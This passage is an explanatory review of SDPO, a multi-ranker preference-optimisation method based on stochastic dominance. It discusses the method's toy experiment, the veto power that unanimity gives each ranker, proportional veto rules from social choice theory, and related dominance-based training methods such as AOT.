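To measure dominance, the researchers took 100 samples from the new policy and 100 from the starting one. They counted how many new samples could each be paired with a different old sample that the ranker liked less. Suppose three new samples are worth 9, 5 and 4 to a ranker and three old ones are worth 8, 3 and 2. Each new sample can be paired with a worse old one, so the score is 100%. But a randomly chosen new sample beats a randomly chosen old one only seven times out of nine. SDPO's scores near 100% are therefore compatible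 with win rates of about 70%.

SPO is the best of the three methods on the utilitarian criterion, with a combined gain of 1.772 against SDPO's 1.090, but ranker 2 loses 0.223 under it. SDPO is the only method that improves the policy for both rankers, which makes it the only Pareto improvement. Its worse-off ranker also does better than the worse-off ranker under either of the other methods. However, ranker 1 gains only about a third as much under SDPO as under SPO.

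If a standard deviation is worth the same to both rankers, SDPO scores higher than SPO once the worse-off ranker gets more than about 64% of the weight. A generalised Gini function with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 therefore narrowly favours SDPO, by 0.50 to 0.45, while one with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 favours SPO.

The combined gains look too large to be averages of the two rankers' gains because the three gains are measured in different units. The results for all three methods are consistent with ranker 1's rewards varying about 1.2 times as much as ranker 2's, and with a correlation of about −0.5 between the two rankers' rewards across the starting policy's trajectories. The rankers' interests therefore conflicted in this task, which makes SDPO's gains for both more impressive.

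RM gained only half as much as SDPO on the combined measure, which is puzzling because a method that trains on the true rewards should do well on it. The researchers report that RM collapsed to a single kind of trajectory despite the bonus for variety, and its scores are consistent with this. If every new sample is the same, the dominance score and the win rate both equal the share of old samples that it beats, and RM's two scores are almost identical. Unequal weights or poor optimisation could explain the low combined score, and either would make RM a weak baseline.

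SPO's robot sometimes avoided the grey regions but usually crossed them, which suggests that ranker 2 was the one who wanted to avoid them. SDPO's robot took both kinds of path and a range of compromises between them.

This is all the experimental evidence in the paper, which is a three-page extended abstract. It covers one toy task with two simulated rankers and has no error bars. The dominance scores aren't whole numbers, so they are probably averages over several sets of samples, but the paper doesn't give the number of sets or the variation between them. SDPO's advantage for ranker 2 is large enough that it may well appear again if the experiment is repeated. The experiment doesn't test whether the method would make useful progress with 20 rankers or on open-ended text.

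### The target and the trained policy

The proof applies to the target probabilities. It also holds for targets built from random samples, because each target dominates its own set of samples and averaging over many sets preserves dominance. A policy that matched the average target exactly would therefore keep the guarantee.

A neural network will match it only approximately. Raising the probability of one trajectory also changes the probabilities of similar ones, including some that a ranker dislikes. Ranker 2's score of 98.8% in the Point Bot experiment may reflect this error, since an exact fit would score 100% apart from sampling noise.

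A developer could test each update before accepting it, as the policy algorithm in *Beyond Expectations* does. The algorithm samples trajectories from the current policy and a candidate, keeps the candidate only if its returns pass a dominance test, and stops when no candidate passes. It uses numerical rewards for a single objective, but the same check is possible with rankings if the rankers are willing to order outputs from both policies. Sampling error would remain, particularly for rare outputs that matter a great deal to somebody.

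The method also depends on what the starting policy produces. If an output that everyone would prefer never appears among the samples, it gets no probability. SDPO shares this weakness with self-play.

### One ranker's veto

If 60% of rankers prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A, the rankers aren't unanimous, so SDPO leaves the policy unchanged. The same happens if 99 rankers out of 100 prefer A, so one careless, eccentric or malicious person can block a change that everyone else wants.

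The veto preserves the starting policy's behavior, whether or not it is fair. In the four-output example, a policy that starts at 90% a and 10% b stays there, though the two rankers have equal claims and maximin would give a and b 50% each. The first ranker's advantage comes only from the data that trained the starting policy.

The veto also lets a ranker gain by reporting a false ranking. Suppose the second ranker in that example moves a from second place to last and reports b, d, c, a. Now a has no unanimous advantage over c or d, so only b can take their probability. The policy produces b 75% of the time whichever ranker goes first, compared with an average of 50% if both are honest. If the first ranker does the same and reports a, c, d, b, no unanimous pair remains and the policy doesn't move, so both end up worse off than if they had been honest. Brandl and colleagues point out that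 under random serial dictatorship nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever their utilities. SDPO still protects an honest ranker from ending up worse off than at the starting point, whatever the others report.

Social choice theorists have proposed weaker vetoes that depend on the size of a group. The *proportional veto core*, which Moulin introduced in 1981, lets a coalition exclude options in proportion to its share of the voters. As *k-Approval Veto* (2025) defines it, a coalition T out of n voters blocks option c if all its members prefer every option in some set S to c and

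|T| / n > 1 − |S| / m

where m is the number of options. With four options, a coalition of 30% can block an option that all its members put last, because 0.3 is more than 1 − 3/4. A coalition of 60% needs to agree on only two better options. One voter in 100 can't block anything. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) extends the idea to complete rankings, where a coalition's objection limits how high an option can be placed.

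*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) gives large groups more power than this. It weights a coalition that disapproves of an option by dividing the coalition's size by the number of people who approve. If all the other voters approve, 10 people out of 100 have a weight of 10/90, or 11%, close to their share of the population. A coalition of 50 has a weight of 1, so half the voters can block an option outright.

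These rules determine which options are acceptable, so a developer would have to adapt them to apply to shifts of probability. Any such adaptation would give up SDPO's guarantee. If an update needed approval from only 90% of the rankers, the other 10% could lose from every update and, after many updates, lose a great deal.

### Reasons to accept the costs

The main argument for SDPO is that it doesn't compare one person's gain with another's loss. Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* traces this approach to Vilfredo Pareto, who proposed his welfare criterion at the end of the 19th century. The criterion requires only that people rank their options, and it counts a change as an improvement only if they are unanimous. The economist Kenneth Arrow went further, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his view that comparing utilities between people "has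 no meaning". For anyone who agrees with Arrow, SPO's combined gain of 1.772 is not evidence of anything, because it adds up different people's gains.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen argued that orderings may be enough for a voting method, but that judging social welfare may justify using more information, such as comparable measures of how well off people are. His argument counts against SDPO when the stakes are obviously unequal. SDPO rules out a change that would spare one ranker serious harm if it would mildly inconvenience another, and few people would call that fair.

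The drawbacks are easiest to accept when people already use and tolerate the starting policy. No group has a reason to oppose an update that makes nobody worse off. The veto then works like a safety check, and a blocked update leaves people with a system they already know.

SDPO can also be the first stage of a longer process. In the four-output example, it eliminates c and d without judging whose preferences count for more. A developer can then settle the remaining conflict between a and b by one of the welfare criteria or by a vote. Separating the stages shows which changes everyone supports and which involve taking a side. The second stage can still leave someone worse off than at the start, so the guarantee covers only the first stage.

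### Other methods based on dominance

SDPO grew out of research on imitation. Brian Ziebart, one of its authors, had earlier worked on training machines to outperform the people they learn from. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues look for behaviour that is unambiguously better than every human demonstration, or that falls short by as little as possible. They do this without knowing which demonstrations are good.

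In *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) use pluralistic stochastic dominance, which compares the imitator's whole distribution of rewards with that of the demonstrations, across a range of possible reward functions. If the imitator only had to match the demonstrators' average reward, it could ignore some of their styles. The training method matches the imitator's trajectories with demonstrations using *optimal transport*, a mathematical theory of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. The dominance score in the Point Bot experiment uses a similar matching. But the imitator has to do at least as well as the demonstrations, whereas SDPO doesn't use demonstrations and measures improvement against its starting policy.

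Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also compare a new policy with the current one on several objectives at once. Under some regularity assumptions, their algorithm reaches a point where no policy in its class can improve on the current one by more than a small chosen amount. SDPO has no such guarantee, and the example without unanimous pairs shows that it can stop too early. But Kaya and colleagues use numerical returns, which rankings don't provide.

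*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) uses dominance to train much larger models, for a different purpose. Its method, AOT, treats DPO's log-ratios as implicit rewards and tries to make the rewards of chosen answers dominate those of rejected ones. AOT sorts the two sets of rewards separately, matches the highest with the highest and so on down, and penalises every match in which the chosen answer's reward isn't far enough above the rejected one's.

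Suppose one pair has implicit rewards of 1 for the chosen answer and 2 for the rejected one, and another pair has 3 and 0. DPO compares the rewards within each pair, so the first pair is in the wrong order. AOT matches 3 with 2 and 1 with 0, so the chosen answer has the higher reward in both matches. Because this version of AOT ignores which answers were paired, it can also learn from datasets with a single rated answer per prompt. A second version keeps the pairs and compares the trained policy's margins with those of the reference policy.

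Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on more than 60,000 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, the unpaired version of their method scored 31.3% and the paired version 29.9%, compared with 27.7% for IPO, 27.4% for DPO and 17.1% for the original model. On six other benchmarks, the methods mostly had similar scores. Each training run took about an hour on eight H100 chips, so dominance can be a practical training objective for language models.

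However, AOT pools its labels, so it doesn't protect individual rankers. In the 60/40 example with a uniform reference policy, the paired version reduces to DPO and produces A 98.3% of the time at β = 0.1. The unpaired version pushes A toward 100%. A makes up 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones, so after sorting, 80% of the matches pair an answer with itself and the other 20% pair a chosen A with a rejected B. No match favors B, so the logistic loss that AOT uses by default keeps falling as A becomes more likely. Starting from the same uniform policy, SDPO would leave A at 50%.
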